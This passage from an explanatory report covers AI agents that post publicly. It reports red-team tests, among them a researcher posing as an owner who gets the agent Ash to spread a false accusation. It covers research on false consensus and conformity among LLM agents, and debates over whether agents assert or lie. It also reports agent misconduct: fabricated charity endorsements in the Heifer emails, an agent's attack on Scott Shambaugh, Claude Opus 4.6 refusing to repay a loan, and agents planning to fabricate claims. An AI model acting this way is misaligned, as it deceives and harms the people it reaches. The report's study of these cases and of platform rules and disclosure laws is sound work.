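In that case, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash. She told it that someone named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and others. It also tried to post on Moltbook but could not, because its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researcher about the message. (The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain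 of the biblical Book of Esther, so no living person suffered.)

A human chose the accusation and told the agent to publish it, whereas the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apparently chose its own target. The case still shows that an agent can pass on a grave accusation without checking it, and that its contacts may take the message seriously. In another test, an agent refused to post a deceptive broadcast that a researcher had written to manipulate other agents. Shapira and colleagues looked for possible failures and did not estimate how often they occur.

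In one of the apparent successes, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account to ask whether it was genuine. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation. If the story had been true, the same checks would have left both agents confident that it was false.

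### How agents come to agree on something false

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure false consensus and gives two causes. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. They also tend to move towards whatever the others seem to think.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. Four initially thought that spiders keep away. One of the four was 63% confident of this, but three rounds later it was 80% confident of the opposite, because the agents kept repeating a plausible story about spiders seeking the nearest cover.

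Older theories of group opinion assume that people average. If Ana is 40% sure of something and Ben is 60% sure, Ana ends up somewhere in between, and the group can never become more certain than its most certain member. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this on eight small models by recording their confidence before and after they read another agent's view, in 73,080 exchanges. The measure of influence was:

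weight = (new confidence − old confidence) ÷ (peer's confidence − old confidence)

Ana's example illustrates three ways the models changed their estimates. If Ana moves to 50%, the weight is 0.5, which is ordinary averaging. If she moves to 70%, the weight is 1.5, and she has become more certain than either of them was. If she drops to 35%, the weight is −0.25, and she has moved away from Ben.

Small biases in these exchanges can add up. If each round raises a group's average confidence in a false claim by one percentage point, a group that starts at 40% reaches certainty after 60 rounds, and a more sceptical group that starts at 20% does so after 80. In simulations of 10,000 agents, which followed a formula fitted to the measured exchanges rather than running language models, populations based on four of the eight models became confident of false claims. The pattern of connections between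 agents made almost no difference. Dhayalkar checked the formula against groups of actual models, but the largest had only nine billion parameters, so the findings may reveal little about the far larger models behind many current agents.

Agents can also appear to agree with a norm they have been told to oppose. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 agents discussed norms such as a compulsory return to the office. Sixteen agents in each group had private instructions to oppose the norm, but their prompt also said they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94% of these opponents publicly conformed. When YS removed the line about fitting in and the suggestion that most others agreed, 52 to 92% still did. These figures count neutral statements as conformity, so some agents may only have avoided the issue. However, a comparison with human ratings suggested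 that the automatic scoring missed some conformity.

YS then had one participant object openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same. This set off a wave of opposition in 48% of discussions with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with any of the other seven models. YS concludes that simulated societies are more stable than human ones, where a single dissenter has sometimes started a revolution. But those dissenters are famous because others joined them, and meetings where one person objected and everyone else stayed quiet go unrecorded. A fair comparison would require running the same discussions with people.

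### How much depends on the set-up

A simulation's design can easily affect how much polarisation it finds. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users with fixed views on AI regulation. When they made the initial network slightly more clustered by opinion, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Doubling the feed from five to ten posts raised it from 54% to 57%. Because the users' views could not change, the simulation measured who talked to whom, not whether anyone became more extreme.

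Those design choices could also matter on a real platform, but others, such as the format of a persona, should not. In a game where two agents could cooperate or betray each other, Ye and colleagues wrote the same persona as either a paragraph or a list. The change in format shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by about one with DeepSeek-V3.2. Two of the researchers also worked on the USC campaign study, which used a single model and one set of prompts. By their own standard, that study still needs to be repeated with other models and wordings.

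Using one model for every user creates a further problem, because 40 copies of Llama share one set of habits whatever personas they are given, while 40 real people have different histories. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which an early like or dislike influenced later votes more strongly than it does among people. If simulated users follow the crowd too readily, they will make coordinated campaigns look more effective than they are.

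Few researchers check for this. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations and found that many relied only on someone's judgement that the agents seemed believable. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) says the field "faces a validation crisis" and instead compares models' comments with what the same users wrote. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with 30 separate months of data from Voat, a Reddit-like site. The comparison covers activity patterns, connections between users, and the content and tone of posts. A simulation that passed such a test could still be wrong about covert campaigns, but its users would behave like a known group of people.

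### Simulated predictions and real networks

Moltbook looks quite different from the simulations. Among the USC campaigners, 56 to 68% of ties ran in both directions, compared with about 20% in the highest estimate for Moltbook. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also reports less reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit. Moltbook's agents also did not settle on lasting leaders.

The simulations probably produce more agreement because they keep the same agents in one conversation, often with a common aim. Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of owners and seldom returned to a thread. The AI Village was closer to the simulations because its agents shared a chat and usually a goal. Its agents talked one another into false beliefs, such as that a charity had endorsed them when it hadn't. False consensus therefore seems more likely in a team of agents than on an open forum where the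 agents have many different owners.

Accounts in real covert campaigns amplify one another, as they do in the simulations, but the audiences are very different. In the USC simulation, over 80% of the politically sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing at most ten campaign posts. Several real campaigns published hundreds or thousands of items and got almost no response. The simulated users had only 49 other accounts to read, so the campaigners never had to compete for attention with millions of people posting about other things.

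## Can an AI agent assert, answer for what it says and earn a reputation?

To assert something is to present it as true. People can also use sentences without asserting anything, as when they ask a question, tell a joke or test a microphone. AI agents have published many sentences that look like assertions, for example that a charity had endorsed a tool or that a software maintainer was a hypocrite. Philosophers disagree about whether these are assertions. The answer affects who should have to defend, correct or apologise for them.

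### What a speaker needs

On one account, people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, which is why "It's raining, but I don't know whether it is" sounds absurd. To assert something in this sense, a speaker has to understand the words and have something like beliefs. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the speaker must also be able to decide whether to say what it believes, so a machine that only prints out its internal state would not be asserting anything.

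On another account, asserting something means committing to defend it against reasonable challenges and to withdraw it if the defence fails. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, also expect speakers to explain their reasons and not to contradict themselves a moment later. The commitment account depends less on the speaker's mind and more on what happens after the claim. Someone has to be able to reach the speaker, who has to remember the claim and respond.

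Suppose a reader tells Wren, the invented fundraising agent, that the owl sanctuary spends 20% of donations on running costs, not the 12% Wren posted. On the knowledge account, what matters is whether Wren knew the figure when it posted it. Wren had read an annual report, but if the report was out of date, it did not know. On the commitment account, what Wren does next matters more. A current model can usually check the source and post a correction, but only if the framework fetches the objection. The agent may also have no record of what it claimed. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood compares such agents to the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who relies on notes to remember people, and adds that the agents sometimes forget to take notes. Whether an agent can answer for what it says therefore depends partly on settings its operator chose.

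### The operator as the real speaker

One way to avoid these demands is to treat the agent as someone's representative. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, developed this view for programs such as route planners. He compares them to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She picks the brand and does the talking, but her father is responsible for the purchase. Similarly, a machine can supply the content of a message while a person or company is responsible for what the message does, such as making a promise. Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable, so responsibility lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". Laws and conventions can help settle who, if anyone, is responsible.

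The best argument for this view is practical. Nickel imagines an airline whose sales software misses a price rise. The company then claims the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. If that excuse worked, every operator would have a reason to let software speak for them. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to answer GitHub comments without asking, could use the same excuse.

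Williams and Bayne object to the view that an AI speaks as someone's representative, because an ordinary chatbot's answer has no obvious person behind it. This is less of a problem for agent accounts, which have operators. A harder objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025), concerns how much freedom the representative has. An actor who reads out a company's statement only passes it on, but a press secretary who chooses her own words makes claims about what her employer thinks, and she needs beliefs and understanding to do so. Agents that write their own posts are more like the press secretary, so anyone who holds the view has to credit them with the beliefs and understanding it was supposed to make unnecessary.

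An operator could get around this by endorsing all of the agent's posts in advance. Williams and Bayne discuss a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and implicitly endorses all of them. Few operators of agent accounts do anything similar, and some disown a post as soon as it causes trouble.

Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025) rejects the idea of a representative because people can't make sense of their conversations with chatbots without holding the chatbots responsible. We then have to broaden our notion of responsibility or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. But even if Nickel's proposal fails as a description of who made a claim, it can survive as a rule about who has to answer for it, much as parents pay for windows that their children break.

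### Whether the agent can answer for itself

Sparrow et al. (2025) take a stricter view in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that if machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't be responsible for whether their outputs deserve belief either. On their view, a machine's "assertion" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. This captures a real problem for readers misled by an agent, who can complain, demand reasons and withdraw trust but may not reach anyone who has to care.

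Still, people learn things from machines. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, point out that passengers learn the same way from an airport loudspeaker announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. They call the computer's version "quasi-assertion", since its designers made it resemble human testimony and hold it to similar standards. In another example, a policeman sends a paperboy to find out how his wife is, and the answer comes back through a chain of neighbours. The messengers vouch only for passing it on correctly, so a person can testify without taking responsibility for the content.

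Sparrow et al. could reply that the airport stands behind its announcements and the wife behind her message. That reply is harder to apply to an agent whose operator never reads its posts. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposed "AI-testimony", a category that fits such posts better. It covers output that states something, seems like a human's statement and reaches the audience with no other human directly involved.

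Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. As Williams and Bayne explain, a sanction works only if people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a complaint button and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism but can't be hurt by it. They put current chatbots in the same position because they see little reason to think that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

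Truth Terminal may fail even the requirement about describing the world, because Ayrey's training gave it a voice but did not reward accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, which refused to repay its loan on Manifold, looks more like a speaker with something to lose, but it was protecting a balance that Sage had told it to increase. It chose to ignore the users who complained, so damage to its credibility did not work as a sanction.

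Williams and Bayne think that Butlin and Viebahn demand too much. The thermometer lacks far more than interests, because it can't explain a reading or switch from reporting to joking. If it could, people would be less sure that it asserted nothing. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and has them imperfectly, so they call her answer a "proto-assertion". Chatbots have a different mixture of such abilities. In one experiment they cite, researchers found patterns inside two models that tracked whether a statement was true. The researchers could make the models treat false statements as true by altering these patterns, which suggests the models had something a little like beliefs.

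The main advantage of this view is that it doesn't require an exact date when a child, or a series of models, began to assert things. Critics reply that asserting is like betting, which a person either does or doesn't do. That objection seems hasty, given how gradually children learn to talk. A more serious limitation is that calling a post a proto-assertion doesn't settle who should correct it. Parents answer for toddlers, who usually learn to answer for themselves, but an agent's operator may be anonymous, and the agent may never become able to answer for itself.

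### Pretending that it speaks

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that people mostly imagine a speaker, whereas the views so far are attempts to identify a real one. He holds that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that users treat it as meaningful in a game of make-believe. His main example is ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory suggests that she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies and would prefer that a colleague not watch.

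This account explains well how sensible people can talk to machines without holding false beliefs about them. It also allows for people learning from machines, as they learn from a calculator by treating its marks as answers. And it fits many of Truth Terminal's followers, who seem to have enjoyed the performance.

But Mallory concedes that a person who argues with a bot on Twitter isn't pretending. Someone who takes the bot for a human is mistaken, as the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment were. People who know that the sender is an AI aren't always pretending either; Rob Pike knew, and his anger was real. Make-believe is therefore a better explanation of chatbots that people choose to use than of agents that approach people uninvited.

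### Three messages

Three earlier cases show where the views come apart:

- **The GOAT endorsement.** Ayrey approved the post, so on Nickel's view he has to answer for it even though the model wrote it. It would not count as AI-testimony for Freiman, because a human was directly involved in publishing it.
- **The attack on Scott Shambaugh.** If the operator really never read it, they probably held no opinion for the agent to express, and for Sparrow et al. nobody testified to anything. Williams and Bayne could count the agent's apology as a partial withdrawal, though the attack stayed online.
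- **The Heifer emails.** Claude Opus 4.1 represented itself as knowing something that its own notes contradicted, and on the commitment account it owed the recipients a correction.

Mallory's view is hard to apply to any of the three cases, because buyers risked real money on GOAT and neither Shambaugh nor the charities had agreed to play a game.

### Lying without saying so

The Heifer emails also raise the question of whether an agent can lie. Lying usually means saying what one believes to be false in order to deceive. Some of Sage's agents wrote in their reasoning that they were going to fabricate something, which comes close to admitting a lie, but the reasoning behind the Heifer emails included no such plan.

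Bernard Williams would probably have called the emails a malfunction. He argued that when something interrupts the route from a machine's internal state to its output, the machine has malfunctioned and has not tried to deceive anyone. Nickel disagrees, because a person can build deception into a machine. He imagines a coffee company that pays engineers to make a navigation system guide drivers past its shops. Freiman and Miller mention a more familiar case, the recorded voice that tells callers they are third in line. The designers may have chosen that number to keep people from hanging up. In these examples the dishonest party is a person. Sage did not design its agents to invent endorsements, so on Nickel's account no one lied in the Heifer emails.

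Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has never treated intent as simply a description of someone's mental state. Courts routinely infer it from conduct or assign it to someone. We could make moral judgements about an agent in a similar way, by checking whether its false claims consistently served its goal. The Heifer claims did, and if honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the tool's image, the probability of ten helpful ones in a row would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The claims were therefore probably not random mistakes, but a model that had only learned the habits of promotional writing would produce the same pattern.

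A better test would be to ask the agent the same question in different settings. If it usually told its teammates that Heifer had declined and told charities that Heifer had approved, "lying" would be a fair description. If it told everyone the same false story, it would more likely be confused. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, and that may describe the emails better than "lying" or "confused".

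### Who deserves the blame

We can hold a person responsible for an agent's post without deciding whether the agent lied. An operator who approves a post is responsible for its content, and one who lets the agent post on its own is responsible at least for the kinds of harm that were easy to foresee. MJ Rathbun's operator could not have predicted that the agent would target Shambaugh, but its persona file and standing instructions made a public quarrel with somebody fairly predictable.

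An article from Stanford HAI suggests that society may sometimes want to hold agents themselves responsible, because agents that adapt to their surroundings can become too individual to predict. Unpredictability is a weak excuse for an operator, though, because the operator chose to release an agent without knowing how it would behave. Punishing the agent would achieve little unless losing its account or its memory mattered to it, and Butlin and Viebahn doubt that current systems meet this condition.

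Sparrow et al. also warn against the opposite mistake, blaming people for claims they never asserted. Some readers made a similar mistake when they blamed Anthropic for the thank-you email to Pike. The developer's responsibility is clearer when a tendency appears across operators. If Claude models readily invent endorsements for anyone who asks them to promote something, Anthropic is the only party that can fix it in training. (The next section covers legal liability.)

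### What a new account costs

Readers who can't find out who is responsible can still look at an account's record. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something publicly should stake some reputation on it. Readers can also use authorship to judge whether a text is worth their time. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), argues that a human expert's authorship is better evidence that a view deserves attention than a language model's.

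A reputation restrains only a speaker who can't easily replace it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem as a game in which strangers meet in random pairs and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

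If nobody can change names, a simple rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates, except with a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheat gains 1 point in the current round (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 points in the next (−1 instead of 1). Cheating therefore brings no expected gain as long as players have at least an even chance of playing the next round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment.

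To illustrate the same problem, suppose an agent account's future standing is worth 90 to its operator, a successful lie brings in 50, and a new account costs 1. Assume for now that readers always discover the lie afterwards and stop trusting the account.

| Treatment of new accounts | What the operator loses | Net result of lying |
|---|---|---|
| The platform allows no replacement | 90 | −40 |
| Readers trust a new account as much as an old one | 1 | +49 |
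| Readers give a new account standing worth 41 | 49 + 1 = 50 | 0 |
| Readers give a new account standing worth 20 | 70 + 1 = 71 | −21 |

When readers trust new accounts fully, a cheat can lose no more than the price of a new account, however valuable the old one was. To remove the profit from lying, readers have to treat newcomers worse by at least 49. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". It is wasteful because honest newcomers are treated worse too.

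Friedman and Resnick proved that once occasional mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement in a large community can do much better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. In theory, a community could avoid that waste and still deter all cheating if everybody stopped cooperating forever after a single betrayal, but then one typing error or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

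The deterrent also depends on how often readers discover lies. If they discover only half, the expected loss from lying is just 45, even for an account that can't be replaced, so a lie that gains 50 still leaves the liar better off. This is a serious problem for claims like the Heifer endorsement, which few recipients would check.

Agent accounts weaken reputation in other ways. An operator can buy accounts instead of starting new ones, as IntelEye did. If a trusted account sells for 20, an operator who ruins its reputation can lose only 20. Friedman and Resnick were interested in how reputation motivates good behaviour, but readers can also use a record to judge a speaker's reliability, whether or not the speaker cares about its reputation. This works only if the speaker stays roughly the same, and an operator can change an agent's model or persona file overnight while keeping the account's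 name, followers and record.

### Making reputations harder to replace

Friedman and Resnick proposed identifiers that each person could obtain only once per community. A certificate provider would enforce this limit without publicly linking the identifier to the person's real name. For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because software is easy to copy. All of an operator's agents would then share one reputation, so the operator could not sacrifice one agent to protect the rest. The account should also show when its model or persona changes, because readers may otherwise rely on a different speaker's record.

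*Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) develops a similar scheme that verifies people without publishing who they are, and relies on lasting standing and credible sanctions. Publicly naming every operator would have helped Shambaugh, who did not know whom to hold to account, but it would also expose people with good reasons to hide, such as members of the AIDS support forums that Friedman and Resnick mention. South Korea once required many websites to verify users' real identities, but its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. A platform could instead keep an operator's name private and reveal it only after serious harm.

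Money can replace some of the distrust of newcomers. In the example, a platform could trust them fully if each new account cost at least 50. But a fee of 50 would keep out an honest person who expected only 30 in benefits from joining. A refundable deposit would burden honest operators less because they get it back, although poorer ones may still be unable to afford it. Somebody also has to decide when an operator forfeits the deposit, and opponents would have an incentive to file false complaints. Makridis would add a community currency that people use to pay for access to others' attention, and would keep this separate from the right to govern the community. Manifold's charge for sending a message is a small example.

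Some claims are too serious to accept on reputation alone. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that if a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary is corrupt, even a reliable chatbot should give a flat yes or no only with a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. This rule would have stopped the agent Ash from spreading its unchecked accusation. Requiring a certificate would be excessive for everyday posts, though many of Grok's fact-checks would benefit from even a link.

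### Earning the right to post

X's Community Notes requires AI systems to earn the right to post notes. In July 2025 the company began a trial in which outside developers could connect AI systems that write notes on misleading posts. A new AI writer starts with practice notes, which an automated evaluator checks. If it does well enough, it can submit real notes, at first only on posts where users have requested one. X labels the notes as AI-written and shows them widely only if people who usually disagree with one another rate them helpful. An AI writer gains or loses privileges depending on the ratings its notes receive, and it can't rate notes.

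The practice notes are a form of dues, but while a person might give up after writing a hundred unpaid notes, an agent could write them overnight for a few dollars. The ratings are a stronger safeguard because operators can't produce human approval so easily. Unlike the penalties in the table, they also reduce the expected gain from a lie. If raters stop nine false notes in ten, a lie that would have brought in 50 brings in only 5 on average, and losing a new account with modest privileges may be enough to deter it.

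This depends on raters recognising false notes. They judge whether a note is helpful, and people with opposing politics can still share a mistake. They can also fail to spot a false claim, as most of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did. Too many notes could exhaust the volunteers, and an operator could try to get other agents accepted as human raters.

This method of rating notes would be hard to extend to most of what agents publish. A note is short, concerns a single post and usually cites evidence, whereas an appeal for donations or an attack on a software maintainer may mix facts with opinions and might do harm before a suitable group had rated it. Raters could still judge an agent's first few posts before a platform let it write to strangers.

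## Platform rules and disclosure laws for agent accounts

An AI writer on Community Notes has to pass a trial before the public sees its notes. Almost everywhere else, an agent can post before the platform decides whether the account broke a rule. Some laws also require people to disclose that a speaker is an AI, and ordinary liability law determines who pays when a post does harm. Companies and legislators wrote most of these rules for scripted bots or private chatbots, so they apply unevenly to agent accounts.

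### What the platforms allow

| Platform | Are agent accounts allowed? | Is a label compulsory? | Does the public learn who operates the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes, through X's own programming interface | Yes | Yes, from the bio and a linked human account |
| Reddit | Yes | Yes | No, though developers register with Reddit |
| Bluesky | Yes | No | Only if the operator volunteers it |
| LinkedIn | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
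| GitHub | Yes, as a "machine account" with a human owner | No | Only if the owner volunteers it |
| Facebook and Instagram | On pages and professional accounts, but not as a personal Facebook profile | Only for realistic video and audio | Not as a rule |

X has the most detailed rules. It requires developers to turn on an "Automated" label, state in the bio that the account is a bot and who runs it, and link the account to one that a human manages. X's *Automation rules* (2026) also require prior written approval for any AI reply bot. An automated account may reply only to people who have contacted it or otherwise asked for a reply, and only once per interaction. Anyone who automates the website instead of using the official interface risks permanent suspension. An agent that operates X through a browser, which is how the AI Village's agents use websites, therefore breaks the rules even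 if its profile clearly identifies it as a bot.

Since February 2026, X's API has rejected automated replies unless the original poster has mentioned or quoted the account, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). A restriction in code is more reliable than a written rule, whether that rule is in a platform's policy or an agent's instructions, but this one doesn't stop people who use scripts to post through the website.

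X's terms also make users responsible for what their software does. A version from January 2026, preserved by ConductAtlas, covers users' prompts and outputs. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) extended this in October to "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". The clause helps X suspend an operator, but it is less useful to a person an agent has insulted, because the contract is between X and the operator.

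Reddit relies on registration, and since 31 March 2026 it has put an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Social Media Today quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as wanting users to know "when you're talking to a person and when you're not". The label applies to accounts rather than text, so a person can still paste in a chatbot's answer without a label unless the community forbids it.

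Reddit may ask an unlabelled account that looks automated to prove that a human is behind it. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks use Face ID or passkeys, which unlock an account from a person's own device, and that Reddit is considering World ID, a separate identity system. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, does not want the company to learn anyone's real-world identity. The checks can establish that a person was present when the account was challenged, but not who writes its posts, since an operator can pass the check and then hand the account back to the agent.

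Reddit is also closing the free interface that most outside bots use. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, reports that developers have registered 14,000 apps. Unregistered apps start to lose access on 12 January 2027, and public access ends for everyone else in March. Developers will then have to build on Reddit's own platform or sign an agreement with the company. This will make it easier for Reddit to cut off a misbehaving bot, although agents that use a browser don't need the interface. Volunteer moderators and academic researchers also use the interface, so it may become harder for outsiders to find or count agents.

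Bluesky lets operators decide whether to label their bots. Its *Community Guidelines* (2025) prohibit fake accounts that deceive others, undisclosed advertising and the sale of accounts, but they contain no general requirement to label bots. In March 2026 the company added a label that automated accounts can put on their own profiles and posts, as Bluesky Directory's *Issue 70* (2026) describes. Its rules for developers are stricter. Bluesky counts any automated interaction that would notify a user, such as a reply or a follow, as spam, which taken literally covers nearly every bot that answers people.

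GitHub's terms require a human to accept responsibility for each machine account, but the account doesn't need a badge and the owner can stay anonymous to other users. Meta's labelling rule covers realistic video and audio but not text, which is what agents mostly produce. The company usually removes covert networks for coordinated deception, whether people or agents wrote the posts.

### A co-founder on LinkedIn

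LinkedIn admits only real people. In *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, an interview introduced by Feltman, the journalist Evan Ratliff describes launching HurumoAI, a start-up whose other co-founders and employees were all AI agents. He told the agents to create their own LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn soon banned every profile except Kyle's. Kyle, the company's chief executive, posted advice about hiring and start-ups and built up more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most of them, but not all, knew Kyle was an AI.

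LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Ratliff to speak about agents and asked him to bring Kyle. The two gave a video talk to more than 500 LinkedIn employees. The next day LinkedIn banned Kyle for what Ratliff recalls as "inauthentic engagement". He replied that people on LinkedIn were not being authentic either, and that half of them already used AI to write their posts. His figure is a guess, but LinkedIn does let people publish text written by AI, even though it doesn't let an AI publish its own posts.

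Kyle's posts had not changed before the ban. The talk had drawn LinkedIn's attention to the account, which had probably survived until then because the company hadn't noticed it, rather than because it was allowed. LinkedIn has also removed profiles of AI "coworkers" that were listed as looking for work, including some openly marked as AI. Landymore quotes a spokesperson as saying that people expect "the people and conversations they find on LinkedIn to be real".

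Verifying an account holder's identity does not guarantee that the holder writes the account's messages. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* describes companies that rent people's ID-verified LinkedIn profiles and use them to send thousands of sales messages. LinkedIn's identity checks were accurate when it carried them out, but someone else now sends messages from those profiles.

### Communities with their own rules

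Volunteer-run projects often set stricter rules for agents than the sites that host them. GitHub requires an agent's account to have an owner, while matplotlib, a project hosted there, requires a human in the loop for each new piece of code. The agent MJ Rathbun had an owner, but its operator said nobody read its contributions, so it could comply with GitHub's rule and still break matplotlib's.

Wikipedia's English edition has long required people to get approval before they run a bot, and holds the operator responsible for its edits. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. After editors banned it, the agent protested in several blog posts that it had chosen the topics itself and cited verifiable sources. Even with good sources,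 editors still had to check the work of a contributor nobody had vetted. The agent's choice of its own topics also makes it harder to say which human was responsible for the articles.

### Labelling the text, the account and the operator

"Disclosure" can refer to a mark on a piece of content, a label on an account, or the name of whoever is responsible. In Wren's case, each would give readers different information. When Wren writes that running costs are 12%, a mark on the reply would show that an AI wrote it. An account label would show that software runs the account, and would stay in place even when Dana typed an announcement herself. Of the three, only Dana's name would help a donor who wanted the figure corrected.

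None of these shows how much a human decided. X's *About automated account labels* describes a labelled account as one that "is not human-run", which would be a poor description of Truth Terminal, since Ayrey approves every post. *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, a proposal for the protocol underlying Bluesky, goes further. It sets out a public record with fields for the operator, the model, the account's purpose and its level of autonomy. The sample record describes an agent as "semi-autonomous" and adds that a human reviews its reports before submission. Such a record would resolve many of a reader's questions, provided the operator filled it in truthfully and kept it up to date.

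Naming an agent's operator also does little good if the operator doesn't answer messages. astral100, an AI agent that writes about other bots on Bluesky, describes a proposal to grade operators as claimed, verified or responsive. The responsive grade is the most useful to someone with a complaint, but it is probably the hardest to maintain because an operator who answers messages now may stop within months.

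### What disclosure laws require

| Law | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: interaction | Providers of AI systems | The system is meant to interact directly with people | It is obvious that the system is an AI; authorised crime detection | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: published text | Those who use AI professionally | AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Human review, with someone holding editorial responsibility | Same |
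| California's bot law, in force since 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot on a large platform | Intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, to deceive them in a sale or an election | Clear disclosure that it is a bot | Up to $2,500 per violation, under a separate state law |
| California's companion chatbot law, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable person would take the bot for a human | Customer service and many video-game characters | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
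| New York's AI companion law, 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Each conversation, with a reminder at least every three hours | Customer service and similar tools | Up to $15,000 a day |
| China's labelling measures, 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who publish AI content | AI-generated text, images, audio or video | A user may request a copy without the visible label, but must then label it when publishing | Set by other Chinese laws |

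Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. It also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add them.

The EU's exception for edited text follows the four-step scale fairly closely. An agent's article needs a label unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Wire by Acutus, which typically published articles 10 seconds after software had finished with them, would struggle to claim the exception. An operator who clicks "approve" forty times a day would have a better chance, but regulators will have to decide how much reading counts as review.

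The Act's duty on published text also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and many agent accounts are hobbies. The duty on interaction falls on the provider, but it is unclear who that is when someone combines one company's model with an open-source framework and their own persona file. The framework's developers can't rely on the Act's general exemption for open-source software, because it doesn't extend to Article 50.

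California's bot law has a narrower purpose, so it does not cover a bot that argues about religion or insults a programmer, even if the bot pretends to be human. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", and it applies only to platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States. Prosecutors also have to prove an intent to deceive. Later Californian laws added duties for companion chatbots and for large image, video and audio generators, but the rules for generators again omit text.

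Other states focus on consumers. Maine forbids businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable customer to think it is human, unless they give clear notice that it is not. Utah requires a business to answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI.

China's measures are the broadest because they make several parties check one another. The AI service adds a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the user declares AI content when posting it, and the platform checks for the hidden label. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI content. These measures apply to content, so a reader may learn that a post is synthetic without learning who set up the account.

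The federal government has tried to limit the states' role. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an operator still has to comply with each state's law unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

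### An agent that promotes a token

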